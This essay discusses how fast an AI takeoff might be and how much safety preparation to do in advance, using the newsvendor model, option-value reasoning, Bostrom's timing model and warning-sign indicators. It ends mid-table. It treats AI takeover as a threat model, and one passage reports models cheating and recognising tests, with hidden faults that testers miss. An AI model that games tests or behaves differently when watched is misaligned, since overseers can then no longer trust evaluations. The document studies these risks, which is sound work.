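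Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at the leading AI companies comes from research on open-ended questions and how much from improving a measurable score. Favaro and Clark argue that major new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If choosing what to research took 5% of a researcher's time before AI, and AI did the rest instantly, Amdahl's law would allow a twentyfold speed-up even if AI's judgement didn't improve. A shortage of chips would probably make the speed-up much smaller.

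Judgement might also improve. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive turn while working with Claude. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. It preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64% of the time in April 2026. The comparison favours the models because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On another 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than the 64% itself, but it measures single steps, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations failed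 mainly over several days.

How quickly judgement improves may depend on whether AI can recognise good research before it can produce it. If an AI reviewer could reliably tell good papers from bad ones, companies could use its verdicts to train better researchers, much as they use automatic checks to train models in mathematics and programming. Kirgis and colleagues saw a hint of this ability in the AI reviews, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Testing the same reviewer on both strong and weak unpublished papers would show whether it can tell them apart.

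## The case for building safety margins before the speed is known

The evidence does not settle how fast a takeoff would be, but companies and governments still have to decide how much to prepare. If they do little until they know the speed, they will be ready only for a slow takeoff.

*Broad timelines* (Ord, 2026) describes a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual, because the experts also find it credible that it won't. Ord was writing about when AI will transform the world, and he expects the uncertainty to last until it is too late for anything but crude emergency measures. The same could be true of uncertainty about takeoff speed. This possibility justifies some preparation, but not necessarily a large safety margin.

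### Unequal errors

A shop has to order its Christmas trees before it knows how many customers will want one. Suppose each unsold tree costs it £10 and each customer it turns away costs it £90 in lost profit. An extra tree is worth ordering if the chance of selling it is above 10%, because at 10% the expected gain (10% of £90) equals the expected loss (90% of £10). The shop should therefore order enough trees to meet demand in 90% of years, even though it will usually have some left over.

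Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to decide how many newspapers to buy for the day. *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012) gives the general rule. If each unit of shortage costs p and each unit of excess costs h, the best order is the quantity Q for which

Probability that demand is at most Q = p / (p + h)

For takeoff, demand is the amount of preparation people turn out to need, which is greater if takeoff is faster. If being underprepared is nine times as bad as being overprepared, p/(p + h) is 0.9, and people should prepare for the 90th percentile of speed, a takeoff so fast that there is only a 10% chance of a faster one. People who prepare for the median speed are assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the two errors are equally bad.

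The ratio of nine is only an illustration, since nobody has measured either cost. The table shows how the answer changes with the ratio, using Davidson's 2023 probabilities for how long takeoff would last.

| Cost of being underprepared, relative to overprepared | Percentile of speed to prepare for | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter as much | 20th | 10 years |
| The same | 50th | 3 years |
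| 3 times as much | 75th | 1 year |
| 9 times as much | 90th | Less than 1 year |

A ratio of 3 is enough to shorten the planning case from three years to one. The ratio must be above 1 for the argument to work, but it doesn't have to be extreme.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this as a common argument for planning around near-term AI, and also gives the case against relying on it too heavily. Money spent on speculative scenarios can't go to present problems. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups, hold back open-source development and even hinder defensive uses of AI. These harms are easy to underrate because they are spread out and delayed, and because nobody can count the inventions people never attempted.

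The ratio also varies between safeguards, so I see no good reason to choose one percentile for all of them. A rehearsed plan for shutting down a dangerous system wastes little if nobody ever needs it, while a year-long ban on training new models would waste a lot if it proved unnecessary. Someone who put the ratio at 49 for the plan and 1 for the ban should have the plan ready for the 98th percentile of speed but judge the ban by the median.

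The newsvendor rule also requires a probability for each level of demand, an assumption that fits Christmas trees better than AI. *Newsvendor under Ambiguity and Misspecification* (2024) points out that planners often don't have these probabilities. Knowing the average and the spread is not enough. Suppose one forecaster sees an 80% chance that safeguards will need 15 months of work and a 20% chance that they will need 40. Another sees an 80% chance of 25 months and a 20% chance of none. Both expect 20 months on average, with a standard deviation of 10. But to cover the 90th percentile, the first would prepare 40 months of work and the second 25. *Moment Ambiguity and the Limits of Robust Stochastic Optimization* (2026) proves that the best orders for two distributions with matching summary statistics of this kind can differ by any factor. The right amount of preparation depends on the chance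 of very fast takeoffs, which is what forecasters know least about.

The simple rule also assumes that each further unit of shortage does the same harm. *Non-parametric generalised newsvendor model* (2021) notes that for critical goods, the harm often grows faster than the shortage or the excess. If a safeguard that is ten months late does more than ten times the damage of one that is a month late, people should prepare for an even faster takeoff than the simple rule implies. But if being a month late is as bad as being a year late, closing only part of the gap achieves nothing. A government that can't fully prepare for the 90th percentile might then do more good by preparing fully for the 70th.

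Unlike the shop, which orders only once, companies and governments can add safeguards after takeoff begins. The longer takeoff lasts compared with the time they need to respond, the less they lose by starting with too few safeguards. Their preparation could also change the speed of takeoff, whereas the shop's order doesn't affect how many people want trees. An inspection rule might slow development, while a technique that made models more reliable might speed it up by making them more profitable and attracting more investment.

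The case for a large margin is stronger for AI safety than for Christmas trees. Leftover trees are worthless in January, but some of what people learn about securing and testing AI would still be useful if takeoff came late or went slowly.

### Where extra work counts most

*Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2014) argued that safety researchers should generally focus on fast takeoffs, because less safety work would get done in them. In a slow takeoff, researchers would have a much better idea of the systems they had to make safe, which could make their work several times more valuable. The public might also become as concerned about AI as about climate change, which could lead to perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as before. A fast takeoff would leave little time for researchers to learn about the systems or for public concern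 to grow.

Suppose that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total amount of safety work, and that the total is 10 units in a fast world and 100 in a slow one. The slope of a logarithm is one divided by the total, so an extra unit is worth 1/10 in the fast world and 1/100 in the slow one. If the chance of a fast takeoff is 20%, the calculation is:

- Fast world: 0.2 × 1/10 = 0.020
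- Slow world: 0.8 × 1/100 = 0.008

The fast world accounts for 0.020 of the 0.028 total, or about 71% of the value of an extra unit, even though the slow world is four times as likely. With these amounts of work, the fast world accounts for more than half of that value if its probability is above one in eleven.

The logarithm is a reasonable choice for someone who has little idea how hard the problem is. Suppose that success requires somewhere between 1 and 10,000 units, and that the true number is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on). Then 10 units give a 25% chance of success and 100 units give 50%. The 11th unit adds about one percentage point, and the 101st adds about a tenth of a point.

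But making a fast takeoff safe might require a large minimum amount of work. If that minimum were 50 units, an eleventh unit would help only if takeoff were slow. A commenter on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay asked whether their conclusion depended on this. The reply was that this possibility should change the estimate only modestly, because no existing argument about the problem's difficulty was robust enough to rule out the easier cases.

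In the example, if the value of work in the slow world stays the same, the slow world becomes more important only for someone who is more than 60% confident that 10 units could not be enough. People who think the problem is as hard as Yudkowsky and Soares do might well be that confident. The example also leaves out safety research that AI might do during takeoff. If AI raised the fast world's total to 100 units as well, that world would supply only 20% of the value of an extra unit, the same as its probability.

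Cotton-Barratt and Ord warned against assuming a fast takeoff when choosing a strategy, because the strategy can affect the speed. In the same example, a fast takeoff has a 20% chance of happening, and the chance of success is 25% if takeoff is fast and 50% if it is slow. A research project that raises the chance of success in a fast takeoff by 5 percentage points adds 1 point overall. A policy that cuts the chance of a fast takeoff from 20% to 10% adds 2.5 points. Someone who assumed a fast takeoff would value the project at 5 points and the policy at zero.

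Their own example was AI that imitates the structure of the brain. Such a system would be hard to understand, which is a serious drawback if takeoff is fast. But it might be worse at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. They suggested it could therefore be the better option overall. They also worried that safety researchers who drew attention to the power of recursive self-improvement might encourage others to build systems that use it.

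### Work that takes years

Some preparation can't be hurried. If a safeguard requires four steps of six months each, and each step depends on the results of the last, it takes two years however many people work on it. A company that begins this work at the start of a one-year takeoff will finish it a year after the takeoff ends.

Some safety work, however, may be better done later. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord weighed the reasons for working early against what he called nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone could spend a decade on the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or on a problem that later tools make easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

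He set four considerations against this:

- Course-setting: the sooner people discover that a field is heading in the wrong direction, the less effort they waste.
- Self-improvement: training, better management and political influence are useful for longer if people acquire them early.
- Growth: an hour spent recruiting people could lead to a hundred extra hours of work later, because some recruits bring in others.
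- Serial depth: some research has to happen in sequence, like the floors of a skyscraper.

Ord was least certain about serial depth, because the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most. He recommended spending more of the next decade on course-setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving more of the specific research for later. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was credible or help the field gain academic respect. In the survey he cited, the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. The most prominent AI researchers gave the same chance by 2050, so he thought most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away.

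That decade is over, and his reasoning now supports a different mix of work. Growth takes time to compound, so a field that grows by 25% a year is about nine times as large after ten years but only about 1.6 times as large after two. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem, because researchers can now experiment on systems that may closely resemble the ones that begin a takeoff. For anyone who expects takeoff soon, both changes favour specific research and finished safeguards.

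Ord's forecast still leaves room for slower projects. In *Broad timelines*, his median date for AI powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong is 2038, with an 80% range of three to a hundred years. He puts the chance of such AI within five years at about one in five. A project that takes five years to have an effect, such as a book, therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He wants governments and academics to do more to hedge against an early arrival, when they would be least prepared, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk neglect long projects. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly argues that developers need an "anytime" approach to safety that they could put in place if powerful AI arrived early.

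The economist Li Gan has put numbers on how much safety research would have to fit into a takeoff. In the scenario of Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a regulator promises to keep the chance of catastrophe below roughly 1% a month, and also promises that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late, so that a rival can't catch up. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The calculation then goes as follows:

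1. Without further safety research, the monthly danger from the final model would be about 57 times the limit. Researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times.
2. If a company used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months. All of them together would take at least 17.2 months.
3. Takeoff would last 18 months at full speed, and the permitted delay adds 12, so there are 30 months available for everything.

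If safety research is less than about 57% as productive as assumed here, the work won't fit into 30 months and the regulator can't keep both promises. But if researchers had already achieved two of the halvings before takeoff began, the remaining work would take about 11 months at the assumed productivity, and it would still fit into 30 months if research were only about 38% as productive.

Gan also describes a plan for the takeoff period in which the company first does only safety research, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. Computing power quadruples every year in the scenario, so a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power to follow the same path, instead of half. In one version, the company puts all the computing power it saves into more safety research, which reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if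 safety research is much less productive than expected. But customers lose all the value of the company's services for the first two years, and 13% of their value over five. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the plan of this kind in which customers lose the least value needs only 7.5 months of research at the start, and they lose about 4% over five years.

These figures are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Research done later in takeoff might be more productive because it would deal with more advanced models, but waiting for it leaves people exposed in the meantime. The calculation is most useful for showing how quickly a year's delay could be used up if safety research proved harder than expected.

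### Irreversible decisions

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher studied irreversible choices, such as developing a wilderness. Suppose developing a valley is worth 20 but destroys its value as wilderness, which is equally likely to be 0 or 30. Developing it now creates 20 and destroys 15 on average, for an expected gain of 5.

Now suppose that people will find out in a year what the wilderness is worth, and that the delay reduces the value of development to 18. If the wilderness turns out to be worth nothing, they develop the valley and gain 18. If it is worth 30, they leave it alone and gain nothing. Waiting is worth 9 on average, more than the 5 from developing now. Economists call the benefit of being able to act on later information "quasi-option value".

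The benefit of waiting disappears if nobody learns anything. Development a year later would gain 18 and still destroy 15 on average, leaving 3 instead of 5. OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes the same point, that delay is pointless if it can't resolve the ignorance.

Losing control of a superhuman AI could be impossible to undo. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is also irreversible because nobody can recall the copies. A company that is unsure whether a system is safe therefore has a reason to hold back even if the expected benefits are slightly larger than the expected harms. This reason applies only if the company learns something from the delay. It could learn a lot by testing the system and its safeguards, but if it only waits to see how fast takeoff will be, it might learn nothing until takeoff has begun.

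The argument can support paying for tests early. Suppose nobody will discover the valley's value without a survey, which costs 3 and takes a year. Paying for the survey and waiting is worth 6 on average, still more than developing at once. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies similar reasoning to firms deciding whether to adopt AI. A firm that only waits sees how the technology develops but does not learn how it would work in its own organisation. A limited trial provides that knowledge without committing the firm to full deployment. Similarly, an AI company could test a safeguard on today's models, and a government could train a small team of inspectors before deciding whether to inspect every company.

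People can use the same theory to argue against early regulation. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* observes that governments rarely repeal regulations, so a regulation is a hard-to-reverse investment, and a government may do better to wait until it knows more. This is a fair objection to detailed, permanent rules for systems that don't exist yet. It has less force against powers that expire after a few years, or that a government prepares now and activates only if evidence of danger appears.

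*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that reversibility is a matter of degree. A bad law might do a lot of damage in the ten years it takes to repeal, but people would still be there to repeal it. The essay also notes that delay can gradually reduce an action's benefits or cause people to miss an opportunity altogether. Both risks apply to holding back AI, which might delay medical discoveries or let a less careful company take the lead. A company acting alone can't keep its options open for much longer than a year if a rival would catch up within that time.

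Irreversibility therefore supports some early measures more than others. The best candidates require few resources, provide useful information and leave people free to change plans later.

### Short and long timelines

Uncertainty about the date raises a similar question about where to direct early work. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) concluded that, other things being equal, people should prefer earlier work and prioritize risks that might come early. A commenter on *Broad timelines* goes further, arguing that most people should focus on short timelines, partly because work aimed at an early arrival usually remains useful if AI arrives late, while work aimed at a late arrival is less useful if AI comes early.

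Forethought's January 2026 research note *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* questions whether this holds for everyone. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. "Leverage" means how much good a given effort would do in one of these worlds, regardless of how likely that world is.

In the 2027 world, fewer people would have worked on the problem, and the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI seizes control from humanity, would probably be higher. An experienced researcher who can start now could therefore make a larger difference. The note also predicts a faster takeoff in that world, partly because the quick software loop would drive it. But there would be little time to train new researchers or start organisations, and probably no one could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars, according to the note. By 2035, donors would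 have had time to build up projects, and might also be able to pay for large amounts of safety work by AI that people could still control.

Preventing a takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is better. Two of the people involved estimated that a future without a takeover would be worth about 30% to 50% more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, and about 55% to 90% more than in the 2045 world. They rated the 2027 world lower mainly because a small group would be more likely to seize power, and the 2045 world lower mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence. On these figures, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would be worth as much as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

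Forethought concludes that work to prevent an AI takeover probably has the most leverage if full automation is two to ten years away. Researchers and policy specialists who can contribute immediately should concentrate on the early part of that range, and funders on the later part. Work to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups that use AI, probably has the most leverage if automation is more than ten years away, because humanity would be more likely to avoid a takeover and so benefit from the improvement.

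The estimates of how good each future would be are very rough. According to the note, a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have favoured the shortest timelines. Probability also matters, because a researcher who could reduce takeover risk equally in the 2027 and 2035 worlds should still concentrate on 2027 if it is more than about one and a half times as likely as 2035.

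## The case for acting later, and how much warning to expect

A year of safety work now might achieve less than a month of it during takeoff. By then researchers would know which systems they had to make safe, and AI could do much of the research. But anyone who plans to wait needs a way to tell when to start.

### Work that AI could do later

Ord's worry about nearsightedness applies most strongly to research that AI will soon do much faster than people. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the example of searching for new drugs by hand. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, extra effort today matters only until that happens. An AI that made the search 30 times as fast could redo a year's work in about twelve days.

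The same might be true of research on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a 2023 essay, sets out the case for using AI to do this research. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most tasks.) Building an AI that can help with alignment may be much easier than solving alignment, and checking research is easier than producing it. Each generation of models could then help make the next one safe.

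A reader of the essay doubted that people could still evaluate AI once it was smarter than them. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did the engineering well but chose poor research directions, which suggests another problem. If safety research depends more on judgement than other AI research does, AI would speed up the other research first, and its help with safety would come late.

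MacAskill and Moorhouse answer a stronger version of the argument for waiting. If superintelligent AI has the wrong goals, it will take over and no other preparation will matter. If it has the right goals, people can ask it to solve their other problems. Either way, only alignment seems to need early work. They accept this for technologies that will probably arrive late, such as nanotechnology, although they would still like a few people to become experts in them. They give four reasons why other work can't wait:

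- Some dangers come first. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control any superintelligence that came later.
- Early decisions set precedents. Countries are now working out rules for autonomous weapons. They will probably make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has survived almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.
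- Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power to a 20% chance of having all of it. Once one of them had won, it would have no reason to share.
- Some steps are slow however capable AI is. Countries can take years to negotiate a treaty, politicians serve fixed terms, and people need time to learn.

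To show why slow steps matter, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 happening in ten years. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Since people don't think any faster, living through those ten years is like living through the century at its normal speed while awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who helped negotiate the end of the real crisis, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

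AI advisers could help people keep up, but government rules on purchasing and data privacy might stop officials from using them. Those rules should also be changed before takeoff. These arguments are more convincing for laws, treaties and institutions than for technical research, and they are weaker if AI speeds up progress only slightly.

### Whether others would do the work anyway

If takeoff is slow, weaker AI systems will cause visible problems before dangerous ones exist, and companies will have commercial reasons to fix those problems. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that many more people might then work on safety than do now. Companies would probably adopt simple versions of obvious methods, such as having current models help check new ones, without encouragement, so early researchers would achieve more by looking for problems that companies are likely to neglect. In a fast takeoff,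 the danger might never become much more obvious than it is today, so the people who already worry about it would have to do most of the work.

This argument assumes that the important problems will be visible. Companies often train chatbots using people's ratings of their answers, which rewards answers that look good whether or not they are. A model with hidden faults sells better than one with obvious faults, so commercial pressure leads companies to fix the obvious ones and leave the rest. For example, a social network has a reason to change a feed that annoys its users, but nobody complains about a feed that misleads them in ways they don't notice. The danger might therefore be no more obvious in a slow takeoff than in a fast one.

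On the other hand, people notice some faults in products they use every day, and small accidents would draw attention to larger risks. Either side could cite Lawrence Chan's observation that models increasingly cheat and recognise when someone is testing them. Testers found these problems, but a model that recognises tests may have other faults that testers can't find.

Even a lot of help could also come too late, because some research has to be done in sequence. Every company able to build dangerous AI would also have to accept the results and apply them. Acceptance could take a long time, as it did for plate tectonics, which scientists took decades to accept. Some commercial work also wouldn't carry over to more advanced systems. For example, a company might make a self-driving car reliable with a thousand small fixes without anyone learning how to control a more general AI.

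### Earlier AI and a slower takeoff

Some people think it would be safer for AGI to arrive sooner. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that many people there consider an early start and a slow takeoff the safest combination. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* tries to reconstruct the reasoning. Its authors had not discussed it with OpenAI's leaders and did not fully accept it themselves. The argument runs:

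1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast or discontinuous one, because people can learn from each system before the next arrives.
2. Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. Researchers can experiment on powerful systems, governments tend to regulate things that already exist, and people adapt to AI by using it.
3. Takeoff is likely to be slower if it begins early. In 2023 there were only a few leading companies, all of them Western, which should have made it easier for them to agree to slow down. There was also relatively little unused computing power.
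4. It could therefore be worth reaching AGI sooner in exchange for a longer takeoff.

The third step is the reason a pause could be dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the computing power used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year. If governments banned larger runs for two years while the supply of chips kept growing at that rate, the first run after the ban could use about 20 times as much computing power as the last one before it. Without a ban, developers would have built an intermediate-sized system and had a year to study it.

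Twenty is probably too high, since companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for larger runs. Governments could also limit chip production during a pause. One reader of the 2023 essay thought this would be easier to coordinate than limits on software, because chips depend on a fragile supply chain that crosses several countries.

Another reader estimated the gains and losses from a six-month pause, assuming that chips and algorithms contribute equally to progress. If only chips keep improving during the pause, developers quickly recover half of the lost progress when it ends. People then gain six months with today's AI and lose three months with more advanced AI, so the pause is worthwhile unless a month with the later AI is worth more than two with today's. A third reader guessed that alignment researchers could do ten times as much with a month during takeoff. At that rate,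 the three lost months would be worth 30 of today's months, far more than the six gained. But this is an argument against pausing before takeoff. Pausing during takeoff would give researchers more time with the systems they most need to study.

The most basic objection is that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mainly on the technology. The commenter who raised it imagined two possible worlds. In one, takeoff is fast whatever companies do and alignment is hard, so speeding up AI lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1% to zero. In the other, unused computing power matters and alignment is only tricky, so speeding up raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If the worlds are equally likely, speeding up raises the average chance from 3% to 25%. With these numbers, speeding up remains the better choice unless the first world is more than 45 times as likely as the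 second. However, this result depends almost entirely on the 45-point benefit in the second world, which is a guess.

Starting early would also do less to prevent a software intelligence explosion. In the growth model, having fewer chips slows research at first but does not change r, which determines whether progress accelerates.

### What delay costs

Slowing AI down would also delay its benefits. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligent AI might be able to save many of them. It compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation.

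His first calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect to live for about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching then gives people more years on average if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If successful AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33%.

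Waiting may be better than either choice if safety research reduces the risk in the meantime. The simplest version of Bostrom's timing model assumes that people have 40 years left on average, so each person has a 2.5% chance of dying in each year of waiting. This is about three times the actual annual death rate. In the model, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 2.5 percentage points multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds. The table applies this rule, assuming that safety research removes the same proportion of the remaining risk every year.

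| Risk removed each year | Launch when risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The best delay is short if safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little. It is also fairly short if the research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes low. Bostrom found that the best delay was usually less than ten years. It is longer for people who are averse to risk and shorter for people who are old, ill or poor, since they have less to lose or less time to wait.

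He then assumed that the pace of safety research changes over time. Before AGI exists, researchers have to guess what it will be like. Once they have the system, he expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly fast progress, followed by diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a version with safety tests, the developer launches soon if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing. The tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

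Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might conclude it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. A pause could also drive development into secret or military projects, let unused computing power build up, or become permanent. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

These results are based only on the interests of people alive today. If future generations matter too, extinction is a much greater loss, and Bostrom's earlier work showed that even very long delays could then be worthwhile. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that he had planned to analyse this perspective but set it aside. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström treats the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

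Another weakness is that the model assumes the risk of an AI catastrophe comes only from launching the system. A company that used the finished system in its own research during the pause would already be taking some of that risk.

Anyone who accepts Bostrom's model still has a strong reason to want as much safety work as possible done before AGI arrives, because that work would shorten the best wait. In the table, if research removes 10% of the risk each year, the best wait is more than nine years when the risk starts at 50%, but eight months when earlier work has already reduced it to 20%. At the current death rate, more than 60 million people die in each year of waiting.

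### Whether people would recognise a warning

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed watching for "canaries", early signs that human-level AI was approaching. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that there might not be ample time between those signs and AGI.

Yudkowsky thought people would not even agree on what the warning signs meant. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even after the smoke made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time.

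Yudkowsky concluded that people hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He predicted that AI would produce many warning signs but no equivalent of a fire alarm, and that experts would be able to dispute every sign until AGI was running.

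Yudkowsky supported this with cases in which even the inventors were wrong. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother flew. In 1939, Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky chose these examples because they were surprising, so they don't show how often experts fail to predict what is coming.

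He also described a conference panel whose members mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One predicted that AI would not reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, a set of language puzzles on which the best score was then 50% or 60%. A few months later, a new method reached about 70%. That was still below the predicted limit, but more than a year remained.

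In his essay, Yudkowsky imagined sceptics pointing out, shortly before AGI, that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI can now do both, although reviewers firmly rejected the papers in the shadow evaluations. He also thought it might not become acceptable to say that AGI was ten years away until the signs were blatant, very shortly before the end. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that AI did about a quarter of the company's research with only high-level supervision, and Hinton and Bengio had joined others in warning that AI could automate most AI research within a few years. Either there is very little time left, or Yudkowsky underestimated how openly people would discuss the possibility of AGI.

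His central prediction has held up better. The AI Futures Project and Mowshowitz drew different conclusions from METR's assessment of Anthropic, and Naam sees gradual progress in the companies' own data. The signs are much clearer than in 2017, but people still disagree about how long there is to prepare.

People can act without general agreement, as OpenAI did when it moved research on Astra to more secure computers in August. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noted that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. Companies and governments could similarly choose a measurable sign in advance, decide what they would do when it appeared, and rehearse. Yudkowsky demanded that anyone who wanted to wait produce a schedule of what they would start and when. Without one, he thought, they would still be saying "later" however close AGI came.

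### What new data could show

CSET brought together researchers, forecasters and policy specialists in July 2025 to discuss what evidence would reveal where the automation of AI research was heading. It published the findings in January 2026. Participants had four patterns in mind:

- Explosion: AI makes research perhaps 20% more productive at first, then 10 times, 100 times and 1,000 times as productive, and overcomes each bottleneck on the way.
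- Fizzle: AI takes over more and more of the research, but further improvements become too hard to find and progress levels off.
- Bottleneck: AI automates some tasks, and people set the pace on the rest.
- Expanding work: each time AI takes over a task, researchers discover that further progress requires something new that only people can do.

In all four scenarios, the share of research that AI does rises at first, so it's hard to tell them apart from early data. CSET found that people who expect slow progress and people who expect fast progress could each explain away evidence against their view. In 2025, for example, AI models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. Someone expecting slow progress could see this as a sign of limited intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame poor software tools that developers would soon improve. Rapid automation of coding might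 speed up the automation of everything else, or coding might be unusually easy to automate because people can specify the task and check the result. If nobody has yet run into a bottleneck, there may not be one, or it may not have started to slow progress.

The table summarises the indicators that CSET proposed.

| Type of indicator | Examples | When it would help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
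| General abilities | Completing long tasks, handling messy tasks, learning new skills on the job | Possibly early | Does not measure automation directly |
| Tests of AI research skills | Engineering, running experiments, having ideas, setting strategy | Possibly early | Differs from real research |
| Signs inside companies | Spending, hiring, tasks that staff give to AI, gap between internal and public models | Possibly late | Companies may keep it secret |

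CSET rated three indicators as both especially useful and feasible to collect now. They are the length of tasks AI can complete, the pace of progress in AI research, and the impressions of researchers at AI companies. It considered messy tasks and learning on the job equally valuable but harder to measure.

The four research skills in the table can be ranked roughly from easiest to hardest to automate. CSET knew of no benchmarks for having ideas or setting strategy, and warned that evidence of progress on the hardest tasks might appear only shortly before full automation. It suggested watching how quickly AI moves from one skill to the next. If AI took two years to get from engineering to experiments and one year from experiments to ideas, strategy might follow within months. Two intervals are too few for a reliable forecast, but could be enough to justify starting a safeguard.

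The time available for a response also depends on how quickly the AI that automates AI research can master other fields. If it needs a lot of data or slow trial and error, there will be a delay before it has large effects outside the company that built it, and governments could use that time to respond. If it learns new skills from a few examples, there may be almost no delay, and a company could make enormous progress in secret. CSET therefore suggests measuring whether AI is getting better at learning from small amounts of data.

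Governments could require companies to disclose these indicators, but this might backfire. Some participants with government experience said companies were already willing to share information informally. Strict rules could give lawyers more control over what companies release, and the required measures could become outdated. CSET also suggests protecting employees who report dangerous activities that are not illegal.

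Although the participants disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion was, they broadly agreed that it was possible and that this justified preparing now. CSET recommends making emergency plans for a sudden rise in AI capabilities. The earlier the warning comes, the more of the work can wait. If a safeguard takes eighteen months to build and a clear sign would appear only a year before the danger, people need to do the first six months of work before the sign appears and can leave the rest until then.

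## How large a margin must be, and what exists today

A safety margin has to cover however much capability grows during the response time. If capability doubles every D months and a response takes R months, capability grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(R/D)

If capability doubles every four months and a response takes eight months, capability doubles twice during the response, so the margin must be a factor of 4. If the doubling time falls to one month, capability doubles eight times during the same response, and the margin must be a factor of 256.

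For example, suppose a company thinks a model would be dangerous once it could complete hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and the company needs eight months to respond. If the length of tasks models can complete doubles every four months, roughly its recent pace, the company has to start responding when models can complete ten-hour tasks. If the length doubles every month, the company has to start when models can complete tasks of about nine minutes, when few people would see a reason to respond.

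The table gives the margin for other combinations.

| Response time | Capability doubles every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
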